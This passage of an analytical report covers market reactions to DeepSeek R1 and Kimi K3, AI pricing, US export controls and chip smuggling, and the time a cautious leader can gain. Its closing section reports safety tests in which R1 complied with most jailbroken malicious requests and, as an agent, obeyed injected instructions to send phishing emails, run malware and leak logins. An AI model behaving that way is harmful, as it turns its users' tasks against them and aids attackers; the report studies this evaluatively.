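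### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave markets a second shock in July 2026. This time they reacted within a day. Taboga compares the two episodes by measuring price changes from the close on the first date to the close on the last:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 (%) | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1 | −5.8 |
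| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Amazon | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1 |
| Zhipu | no figure | −35.1 |

The broad indices fell by almost as much after K3 as after R1, but over two trading days instead of one. The losses also fell on different companies. Taboga argues that R1 changed what investors believed about the cost of producing AI, while they learned from K3 that there was one more good supplier at roughly the existing price. A new supplier is worst for companies that sell much the same thing and little else, such as Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also make open-weight models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares hardly fell.

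This explanation fits the prices, but the comparison is weaker than the table suggests. Taboga has no January 2025 figures for Zhipu or MiniMax, so it is unclear whether R1 would have lowered the share prices of rival Chinese developers as much. Investors were also revaluing chip shares generally in July, and the war between the United States and Iran had intensified again. InternetUA reports that the chip index lost about 10% over the whole week of K3's release. If that is the index in Taboga's table, it had already lost between 4% and 5% before K3 came out.

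Markets elsewhere moved more. South Korea's and Taiwan's fell by more than 6% and Japan's by 4%, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). Chinese chipmakers rose because investors expected competition among AI developers to increase infrastructure spending, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). The article also cites a market analyst who put the fall in OpenAI's and Anthropic's estimated values at $314 billion. Futures tied to the two companies' expected share listings fell 5.0% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Anthropic, much less than Zhipu's shares, though these futures trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges.

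Analysts, having learned from January 2025, expected demand for computing to keep rising, according to *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026). Within days, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them.

### What users paid and which models they used

DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek claimed that R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1, depending on the task. R1 was also cheaper than ordinary chatbots such as GPT-4o, which cost $2.50 and $10. A low price can mean that a company is selling at a loss, but anyone with enough chips could run R1 and sell access to it, which tied its price to the cost of renting chips, as Taboga observes.

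DeepSeek's free app reached the top of Apple's charts in the United States, Britain and China, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Chart rankings reflect recent downloads, so they are better evidence of curiosity than of lasting use. CAISI counted a rise of nearly 1,000% in downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites between January and September 2025. Those downloads are also hard to convert into use, because a single downloaded copy can serve a million customers or never be run.

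Many Chinese companies said they had quickly adopted DeepSeek or planned to. Starting in March 2025, Zhao asked 925 listed companies about their use of it through official investor websites, and nearly all replied. Just over 23% said they had already deployed DeepSeek, and another 32% said they planned to. Some may have exaggerated, because their answers were public and investors were rewarding companies for using AI.

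OpenRouter's traffic is a more direct record. Taboga's estimates count the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI together:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Four US companies' closed models (trillion tokens) | Their share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23 |

The American companies' share of traffic hardly changed in the year after R1's release, so whatever its effect on share prices, R1 took few of these customers from the leaders in that time. Over the following six months, the American companies' share fell steeply, even though their own traffic nearly tripled.

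Many companies besides DeepSeek also gained from the later shift. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), Xiaomi accounted for nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens within 12 months of releasing its first model, and a model from the food-delivery company Meituan reached the top three in June 2026. DeepSeek's own share in mid-2026 must therefore have been well below the 77% held by all models other than the American companies' closed ones.

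OpenRouter's customers are not typical AI users, since they are mostly developers and have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. Its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT's app and companies that buy directly from Anthropic. Token share is also a poor measure of spending. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from mid-2025 in which closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. If those prices still held in July 2026, the American companies' 23% of tokens would have accounted for about 70% of spending.

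Customers who pay so much more may be buying reliability, legal guarantees or a product built around the model, and some want to avoid the work of switching. Still, the savings can be large enough to make them switch. Lindy, an American start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The delivery company DoorDash uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for easier ones.

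### The cost of finishing a task

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use, because some models use far more tokens than others to reach the same answer. CAISI has therefore compared the cost of whole tasks. In September 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.

By May 2026 the result had mostly reversed. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model and the only American one it judged close enough in both ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. V4 Pro cost over twice as much for new input, but less for output and only a fifth as much for input it had recently processed and stored, so which model is cheaper depends on the task. CAISI counted only tasks that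 both models solved, so the comparison excludes the cost of failed attempts.

K3's price per output token was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it produced about twice as much output as a typical model on Artificial Analysis' tests. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The same tests cost $712 with GLM-5.2. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, also describes K3 as cheaper than its American rivals and more expensive than other Chinese models.

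### How rivals responded

OpenAI cut prices and released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January 2025, 11 days after R1. It had announced the o3 family in December 2024, so it had probably planned the release before R1 came out. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, a family of open-weight reasoning models small enough to run on modest hardware, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced its Nemotron 3 open models. Taboga sees such releases as a familiar software industry strategy of giving one product away and earning money from related products and services. R1 may have encouraged these releases, but Google had been publishing its open Gemma models since early 2024.

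Other Chinese developers responded with open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, Moonshot's K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 in July, and MiniMax's M2 in October. Within days of K3's release in July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 and topped Artificial Analysis' index. Some commentators suspect that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such moments, though no public evidence confirms this.

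### Share prices and the length of a lead

In the simplest model of a share price, the price *P* is

*P* = *E* / (*r* − *g*)

where *E* is the company's yearly profit, *r* the return that investors demand and *g* the rate at which they expect profits to grow for ever. Nvidia's shares were trading at 56 times its earnings, which makes *r* − *g* about 1.8 percentage points. Raising that to 2.15 points is enough to cut the price by 17%. The largest one-day loss in Wall Street's history could therefore have come from investors lowering their forecast of Nvidia's long-run growth by less than 0.4 points a year. The real calculation is more complicated, but any share that depends on profits far in the future is about as sensitive.

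The formula does not include who has the best model. Share prices reflect what investors believe about profits, and those beliefs can change sharply while the lead stays the same. Nvidia sells chips to both leaders and followers, so it can prosper while the distance between them shrinks. Zhipu lost a third of its value in two days, though its models had not become any worse. On Epoch AI's index, R1 and K3 were each between four and a little over five months behind when they came out, yet Nvidia's shares fell almost four times as far after R1 as after K3.

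## DeepSeek's chips, export controls and other government measures

DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia chips while American export controls meant to hold Chinese developers back were in force. Some people concluded that the controls had failed, and others that R1 made them more urgent. Both conclusions depend on which chips DeepSeek had and when it got them.

### Which chips DeepSeek has had

DeepSeek's papers mention two kinds of chip. The company tested methods on A100s, of which High-Flyer had about 10,000 by 2022, and it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and R1 on 512. The papers describe particular training runs and don't list everything the company owned. DeepSeek would also have had good reason to hide any banned chips. Gregory Allen, who studies AI policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed out in his congressional testimony, *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive* (2025), that disclosing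 them would mean confessing to a breach of American law.

| Chip | Claimed number | When Nvidia could lawfully sell it to China | Best evidence that DeepSeek had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 10,000 | until October 2022 | DeepSeek's papers (use, not number) |
| H800 | 2,048 or more | until October 2023 | DeepSeek's papers and Nvidia's statements |
| H20 | 30,000 | until April 2025, later by licence | an estimate by Patel and colleagues |
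| H100 | 10,000, or "large volumes" | never | unnamed people, including an American official |
| Blackwell | several thousand | never | unnamed people, including an American official |

The design of V3 supports DeepSeek's claim to have used H800s. The company's engineers wrote elaborate software to cope with slow links between chips, and much of that effort would have been wasted on H100s, which have fast links. The analyst Ben Thompson made this argument, and Allen considers it strong evidence. It shows that DeepSeek had many H800s, but DeepSeek may have had other chips too.

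Nvidia's internal records also refer to 2.788 million H800 hours for V3, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) to the Secretary of Commerce. DeepSeek published the same figure, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it. The records also describe Nvidia's engineers helping DeepSeek train more efficiently. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, objected to that help but acknowledged that DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist at the time and looked like an ordinary commercial customer.

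The main dispute is over H100s. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of them and had tried to evade the controls through shell companies in Southeast Asia, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official spoke anonymously and would not say whether the attempt had worked. Three other unnamed people told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s acquired after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that one American executive had claimed. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated that DeepSeek's chips were lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and it may know little about chips resold by smugglers.

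Officials who have spoken on the record have added little. Howard Lutnick, soon to be Secretary of Commerce, told senators in January 2025 that DeepSeek had found ways around the controls, but gave no details. The committee published its report on DeepSeek on 16 April 2025. Its announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), put the number of Nvidia chips at over 60,000 and said DeepSeek "may have" obtained them by circumventing the controls.

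That total matches the sum of Patel and colleagues' estimates: 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. If those estimates are right, Nvidia could at some point have legally sold China 50,000 of the 60,000 chips, and only the H100s must have been smuggled. The committee added no evidence of its own for the total.

Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025. Local media linked the case to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but Reuters reported the link only as their claim.

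DeepSeek probably had some H100s. R1 is much less likely to have depended on them, since even V3's final training run needed only about a fifth of the H800s that Patel and colleagues think the company had. Banned chips could have helped with experiments or serving customers, but no outsider can say how much.

### Claims about Blackwell chips

The claims that DeepSeek used Blackwells, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100, concern its later models. In December 2025, six people told The Information that the company was using several thousand smuggled Blackwells (*DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*). Smugglers had reportedly installed the servers in countries allowed to buy them, then taken them apart and brought the pieces to China. DigiTimes (2025) adds that shell companies set up complete data centres to pass inspections by Nvidia's partners, and that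 couriers then carried the processors across borders in suitcases.

Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched" and said it had received no tips about "phantom data centers", according to Gizmodo. Its denial covers only that route and leaves open whether DeepSeek got Blackwells from somewhere else.

In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official went further, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the company was expected to remove technical traces of them, according to Arab News. This agrees with The Information's article, but that article had been public for over two months and the official would not say how the government knew, so the official may not have had separate evidence. Both accounts should be taken seriously as claims about V4, which DeepSeek released that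 April, but they are not evidence about R1.

If true, they also suggest that the controls matter. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, argued that Chinese companies rely on smuggled Blackwells because they are so short of Chinese chips.

### Moving to Huawei

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that after R1's success, Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips, but that DeepSeek had persistent technical problems when it tried to train R1's planned successor on them. Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend chips for inference, which means running a finished model.

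Inference is easier than training because a training run can fail if one of its thousands of chips fails, whereas a company serving customers can send a request to another machine. Software is another obstacle, since developers have spent years building on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Allen expected moving all of DeepSeek's work to Huawei's equivalent to take several years.

DeepSeek has since favoured Huawei more openly. It gave Huawei access to V4 several weeks before release, so that the model would run well on Huawei's Ascend chips, but did not give early access to Nvidia or its American rival AMD. Ben Bajarin, a technology analyst quoted by Virginia Business, thought this would have minimal effect on the two American companies, because few businesses run DeepSeek's models themselves and AI coding tools have cut the time to adapt software from months to weeks.

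DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at the data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the plan. That is 78 times as many chips as it used for V3. But Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told senators in December 2025 that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones. If that ratio holds for the 950DT, the site's chips would be equivalent to about 40,000 of the best American chips of that time.

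Supply is also uncertain. Allen calculated that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, could make millions of Ascend chips a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, though Huawei also needs that capacity for phones and laptops. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If he is right, DeepSeek's one site would need most of a year's production at the 2025 rate.

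### Did R1 show that the controls had failed?

The first version of the controls, the October 2022 rule, failed by the standard of the officials who wrote it. Government sources told Allen that officials had expected the rule to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under only one of the rule's two thresholds.

Nvidia had a quicker way to make a lawful version of the A100, called the A800. It builds spare parts into its chips to allow for manufacturing defects, and can disable parts of a finished chip by blowing tiny fuses. It slowed the A100's links this way, and the H800 was the equivalent for the H100.

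Former officials told Allen that the government had understood by December 2022 that the rule would not work as intended. The government did not close the gap until October 2023. Over roughly that year, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, although that figure includes other products.

The same history supports a different reading of R1, that the controls had not yet taken effect. If DeepSeek bought its H800s while they were lawful, as Nvidia says, then R1 shows what a good team could do with the chips the first rule allowed. A ban on new sales doesn't stop old chips from working, but it should hurt more as American companies move to newer generations that Chinese companies can't buy.

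That prediction can be checked against the lags measured since. DeepSeek's lag on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled during 2025, as one would expect if the controls were starting to take effect, but larger American budgets could also explain the increase. Moonshot, which is under the same controls, was only four to five months behind with Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Leaks in the controls weaken the test further. NDTV reported in June 2025 that Chinese companies could lawfully rent banned chips in data centres outside China, unless the company was on a trade blacklist or the exporter knew that the chips would help develop weapons of mass destruction. Smuggling had also become a large business by early 2024. Allen cites eight networks that each gave journalists evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Together, those deals come to at least $800 million, enough for about 27,000 H100s at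 $30,000 each. To deceive inspectors, some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines.

Chinese companies got around controls on chipmaking equipment in a similar way. According to Allen's industry sources, two Chinese companies bought American tools lawfully by promising to make only older kinds of chip. They had too few customers to use all the machines, and in late 2024 they agreed to sell some to SMIC, which was not allowed to buy them.

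R1 is good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed and enforcement was underfunded. It does little to show that a well-designed rule could not work, because DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that the government had allowed Nvidia to sell.

### Did the controls make DeepSeek more efficient?

A third view is that the controls backfired by forcing DeepSeek to work more efficiently. Julia Stoyanovich, director of New York University's Center for Responsible AI, told a House subcommittee that a technological cold war benefits nobody, because people "figure out a way to do things differently, cheaper, and better", according to NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*.

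Some of V3's engineering fits well with the idea that a shortage of chips pushed DeepSeek to be efficient, since DeepSeek designed it around the H800's slow links between chips. Other savings, such as compressing stored attention keys and values, work on any chip, and American laboratories had probably found similar ones without being short of hardware.

Amodei denies that the controls were the main cause. He thinks DeepSeek was not much more constrained by resources than American companies and simply had very talented engineers. His argument relies partly on the uncertain estimate of 50,000 chips. Allen offers another explanation, based on High-Flyer's history. Trading firms often run their own data centres and work hard to make them faster, so DeepSeek inherited people with that habit. DeepSeek also had Nvidia's help.

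In July 2024, before V3, Liang called the chip bans his company's main problem. But he also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times the computing power of foreign ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity had already made them more efficient.

Even if scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient, the controls could still have slowed it down. A company's effective computing power for training is the number of chips it has multiplied by how much it gets out of each. If controls halve a company's chips and it becomes 1.5 times as efficient in response, it has 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the effective computing power it would otherwise have had. DeepSeek then published its methods, so its American rivals could become as efficient without the shortage.

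### Amodei's case for tighter controls

Nine days after R1's release, Amodei wrote that it made export controls "even more existentially important". He argued that companies use every gain in efficiency to build better models, so cheaper training does not reduce the value of chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. If China could not get that many, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. They might then use them to build still better ones and make their lead last.

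On this view, DeepSeek's few tens of thousands of chips do not prove that the controls failed. Amodei did not think the controls were ever meant to stop purchases of that size. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. The smuggling that Allen describes is close to $1 billion.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, argue that selling advanced chips to China discourages companies like Huawei from redoubling their efforts to catch up, according to Arab News. DeepSeek's plan for 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips is the kind of demand they warned of. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) answers that Beijing wants foreign chips only until it can make its own, so sales would help Chinese companies in the meantime without changing that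 goal. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia gains from sales to China and Anthropic, where Chhabra works, gains from restrictions on its competitors.

A stronger reply uses Amodei's own figures. Suppose that controls cut a follower's computing power by a factor of *k*, and that the computing needed for any fixed capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. The follower then reaches that capability later by

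ln *k* / ln *g* years

Amodei put *g* at about 4. Halving a follower's computing power therefore delays the follower by six months, and cutting that power to a tenth delays the follower by about 20 months. The calculation assumes that the follower's computing power stays constant and that it learns of new methods as soon as the leader does. Under those assumptions, controls delay a follower from reaching a given dangerous ability but do not prevent it from doing so.

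Amodei's argument can still hold despite this, because he was mainly concerned with who would have the most powerful systems first and in the greatest numbers. The argument depends on *k* growing, which he expected to happen as American companies installed chips that China couldn't buy. But R1 was a case of a follower matching a fixed capability, which controls can delay only for a limited time, and his argument is less useful to a government that wants to stop the next such case.

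Chhabra asked what the competition would look like without the controls, and judged that they had meaningfully constrained China. He pointed to an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping admitted to shortcomings in "key core technologies". But nobody can observe the competition without the controls, and an admission of weakness in chipmaking does not show how many months that weakness has set China back.

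### American decisions after R1

On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, President Trump called DeepSeek's release "a wake-up call for our industries" and said that cheaper methods could be a good thing. His administration's later decisions did not follow one direction, and only some of them were related to DeepSeek.

| Date | Decision | Connection with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the diffusion rule | Came a week before R1 |
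| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell H20s to China | Followed R1; officials gave another reason |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department abandons the diffusion rule | Followed R1; officials gave other reasons |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan orders tests of Chinese models | Covers Chinese models in general |
| July and August 2025 | The government agrees to let H20 sales resume | Followed R1 |
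| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of H200s | Followed R1 |
| December 2025 | The defence act bars DeepSeek from military devices | Names DeepSeek |
| June 2026 | The administration holds off blacklisting DeepSeek | Concerns DeepSeek directly |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed | Not about DeepSeek |

The diffusion rule divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy, and China remained barred. The rule was partly meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The Commerce Department dropped it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, saying it would burden American companies and offend friendly governments.

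Officials said they restricted the H20 because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Of the measures, this is the easiest to mistake for a response to DeepSeek, because the administration imposed it a day before the House committee published its report, as Gizmodo notes. *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), from the law firm Mintz, discusses the two together. But officials had told Nvidia about the licence requirement the week before. DeepSeek's success may well have influenced them, and Amodei had called for a ban on the H20 in January, in his essay about DeepSeek.

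Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it up to $5.5 billion. In July it announced that the government would grant licences after all, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. That summer Trump also suggested that he might allow sales of a weaker version of the Blackwell, but later changed his mind, Arab News reported.

In December 2025 Trump permitted sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than either the H800 or the H20, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. A rule issued in January requires exporters to certify that the chips will not serve military purposes. The House Select Committee on China then cited DeepSeek as its main example of why such promises are worthless. Its chairman, Moolenaar, argued that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as a civilian company and that Chinese military units later adopted DeepSeek's models.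 He wanted strict enforcement even if that kept every H200 out of China. In late February 2026 disagreement over these safeguards was still holding up shipments, and the rules still barred all Blackwell chips.

By late 2026 the Commerce Department was also pursuing intermediaries. On 23 November it put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, on the Entity List, which cuts it off from American chips, according to *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026). The listing addresses the route through Southeast Asia that officials had described in DeepSeek's case, but DeepSeek was not the reason for it.

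### Bans and blacklists aimed at DeepSeek

Governments acted against DeepSeek's app much faster than against its chip supply. Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the app on 30 January 2025, ten days after R1's release, because it was dissatisfied with DeepSeek's answers about users' personal data. Within about a week of that order, Texas, Taiwan and Australia had banned DeepSeek from government devices, and several South Korean ministries had blocked access. The Czech government followed in July.

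All of these measures name DeepSeek, and the governments' main concern is where users' data goes. DeepSeek's app sends it to servers in China, where the law can compel a company to hand it over. The bans don't show how capable R1 seemed to governments, and they do little to limit the model's spread, because anyone can run the open weights on their own machines without sending data to China.

Running the model locally does not remove every risk. The security company CrowdStrike tested R1 that way and found that it was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned subjects China's government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike could not determine why. Moolenaar cited this result when he asked the Commerce Department to restrict Chinese AI models in the United States.

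Congress singled out DeepSeek in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act requires the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from the devices of the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors. It makes exceptions for research, testing and some work such as counterterrorism. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was broader and directed CAISI to examine leading Chinese models for censorship and for alignment with the Communist Party's positions. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models that September as a result.

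The measure that could have hurt DeepSeek most, adding it to the Entity List, has not taken effect. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a panel of several government departments had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing would have repeated the ban on chip sales to China and, under the rules Reuters described in 2025, also ended DeepSeek's right to rent American chips abroad.

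*DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026) reported that the alleged ground for the listing was support for China's military and intelligence services. The State Department official had made the same allegation a year earlier and said that DeepSeek appeared over 150 times in procurement records of China's armed forces and related bodies. Reuters could not verify the records. Military units can download an open-weight model without the developer's help, so such records prove cooperation only if they show DeepSeek supplying a service. The official claimed that DeepSeek had supplied services to military research institutions.

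### Beijing's treatment of DeepSeek

China's leaders publicly recognized Liang almost at once. On the day R1 came out, he attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, and in February 2025 he was among the business leaders Xi Jinping met in Beijing. State-owned companies and local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. In August the government published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI throughout the economy. The plan continued a policy older than R1 and was not a response to DeepSeek.

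Official favour came with restrictions. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely, apparently because of fears that they might leak secrets. DeepSeek publishes its weights and much of its method, so its staff's skills are among the few things left to protect. If the Financial Times was right, the pressure to use Huawei's chips also delayed DeepSeek's next model.

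China has also discouraged companies from buying the American chips that the US agreed to sell. Two weeks after the H20 reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible security flaws in the chip, and officials urged companies to avoid it. Bajarin thought DeepSeek's decision to withhold V4 from Nvidia and AMD was probably part of a government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China, though Reuters could not establish why DeepSeek did so.

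These policies make the effect of the export controls harder to measure. If DeepSeek fell behind because it spent months trying to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, the delay would be due partly to the American ban on better chips and partly to the Chinese government, which was willing to slow its best-known AI company to build up Huawei.

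## Whether a careful leader can rely on its lead

Export controls matter to AI safety because they might lengthen the time that a careful developer can afford to wait. The case for relying on that time, and the worry that R1 raised about it, can be set out in four steps:

1. Making a new model safe takes time. Its developer has to test it, fix the faults it finds and protect the weights from theft.
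2. A developer with a lead can take that time before a less careful developer reaches the same capability.
3. R1, and most measurements since, suggest that the lead over the best followers lasts months.
4. Caution by the leaders alone therefore buys months at most.

Take a delay of six weeks, or 42 days, and set it against several leads, assuming that the follower keeps working at the same speed:

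| Lead | Length in days | Share used by one six-week delay (%) | Six-week delays it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1's release to R1's release | 46 | 91 | 1 |
| o1-preview's release to R1's release | 130 | 32 | 3 |
| CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8 months | about 243 | 17 | 5 |
| One year | 365 | 12 | 8 |
| Two years | 730 | 6 | 17 |

A six-week delay uses about a third of a 130-day lead and about a sixth of an eight-month one, so a leader can delay once and still be ahead. If it waits six weeks before every new model and never makes up the time, three delays use nearly all of a 130-day lead.

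### What the follower does while the leader waits

The table treats the follower as independent, meaning that it would reach the next capability on the same day whatever the leader did. A leader that arrives *d* days late then loses *d* days of its lead. A follower that can only copy is different, because it has nothing new to copy until the leader moves, so it arrives *d* days late too and the lead stays the same. If a share *s* of the leader's delay passes on to the follower, a lead of *L* days shrinks to

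*L* − (1 − *s*)*d*

With a 130-day lead and a 42-day delay, the leader keeps 88 days if *s* is 0, 109 if it is 0.5, and all 130 if it is 1.

In 2024 DeepSeek was probably close to the independent end. It had published GRPO before o1-preview came out, and its method worked without o1's outputs. If the accusations of large-scale distillation in 2026 are right, *s* has probably risen since. But a follower needs only one good model to copy, so if Anthropic waits while OpenAI keeps releasing, Chinese developers can copy OpenAI's models and Anthropic's delay will hardly slow them. The leading companies would therefore lose less of their lead by waiting together than any one of them would by waiting alone.

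When a follower publishes its model's weights, the leader's head start ends for good, because nobody can recall the weights. DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025, but anyone who had downloaded the January version could keep using it. Any defences the public needs against a capability therefore have to be in place before the first open-weight model has it.

### R1's safeguards

The argument also assumes that the follower is less careful than the leader. Tests of R1 mostly support this. In September 2025 CAISI found R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, but the model still complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. On average, agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions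 meant to divert them from the user's task. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

DeepSeek's own results look much better at first sight. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, it reports an average safety score of 95.0% for R1 on six public benchmarks, slightly above o1's 93.6%. It also wrote 1,120 questions of its own, in Chinese and English, about crime, discrimination, harm to people and ethics. It asked them directly and then again with jailbreak prompts, and had a version of GPT-4o judge the answers:

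| Model | Unsafe, asked directly (%) | Refused, asked directly (%) | Unsafe under attack (%) | Refused under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

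The filter explains most of the apparent conflict with CAISI. DeepSeek's online service checks suspicious conversations with a second model and withdraws unsafe answers, and the good scores are for R1 with this filter. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so it tested R1 without the filter. DeepSeek's figure for R1 alone under attack, 85.9%, is not far from CAISI's 94%, though the two tests used different requests and different versions of R1.

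Both comparisons are slightly unfair to R1 as a model. DeepSeek notes that its figures for other companies' models include those companies' filters, and the same is probably true of some of CAISI's American results, since nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can download GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. But the unfiltered figure is the right one for judging the danger of an open release, because a person who wants harmful answers will not install a filter.

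DeepSeek made V3 and R1 from the same base model, yet R1 gave unsafe answers under attack more than twice as often as V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and reported that R1 could write attacks that worked on models from Google and Meta. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) instead found R1 safer. R1 gave no harmful answers to the paper's risky questions and refused about 68% of them, while V3 gave a few harmful answers and refused less often. Which model is safer in ordinary use seems to depend on the test. R1's weakness under attack is better established, because DeepSeek and CAISI each found it.

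Amodei told ChinaTalk soon after R1's release that a model's power was what counted, and that publishing the weights of a weak one was no great concern. R1 solved only about a sixth of the hacking challenges in CAISI's tests. R1's lack of safeguards would be far more serious in the open-weight models of 2026.

Followers' safeguards may be getting better. CAISI thought Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to attack than other Chinese open-weight models, though it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Outsiders can add safeguards to an open-weight model as well as remove them. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) presents versions of R1 retrained to refuse harmful requests while keeping their reasoning ability. Such retraining helps a business that wants a safer model, but it doesn't stop others from using an unsafe one.

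Publishing test results is another sign of care. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, states that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and that none had disclosed tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic competes with these developers, and companies may test without publishing, but outsiders have little other evidence.

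### Anthropic's six-week delay

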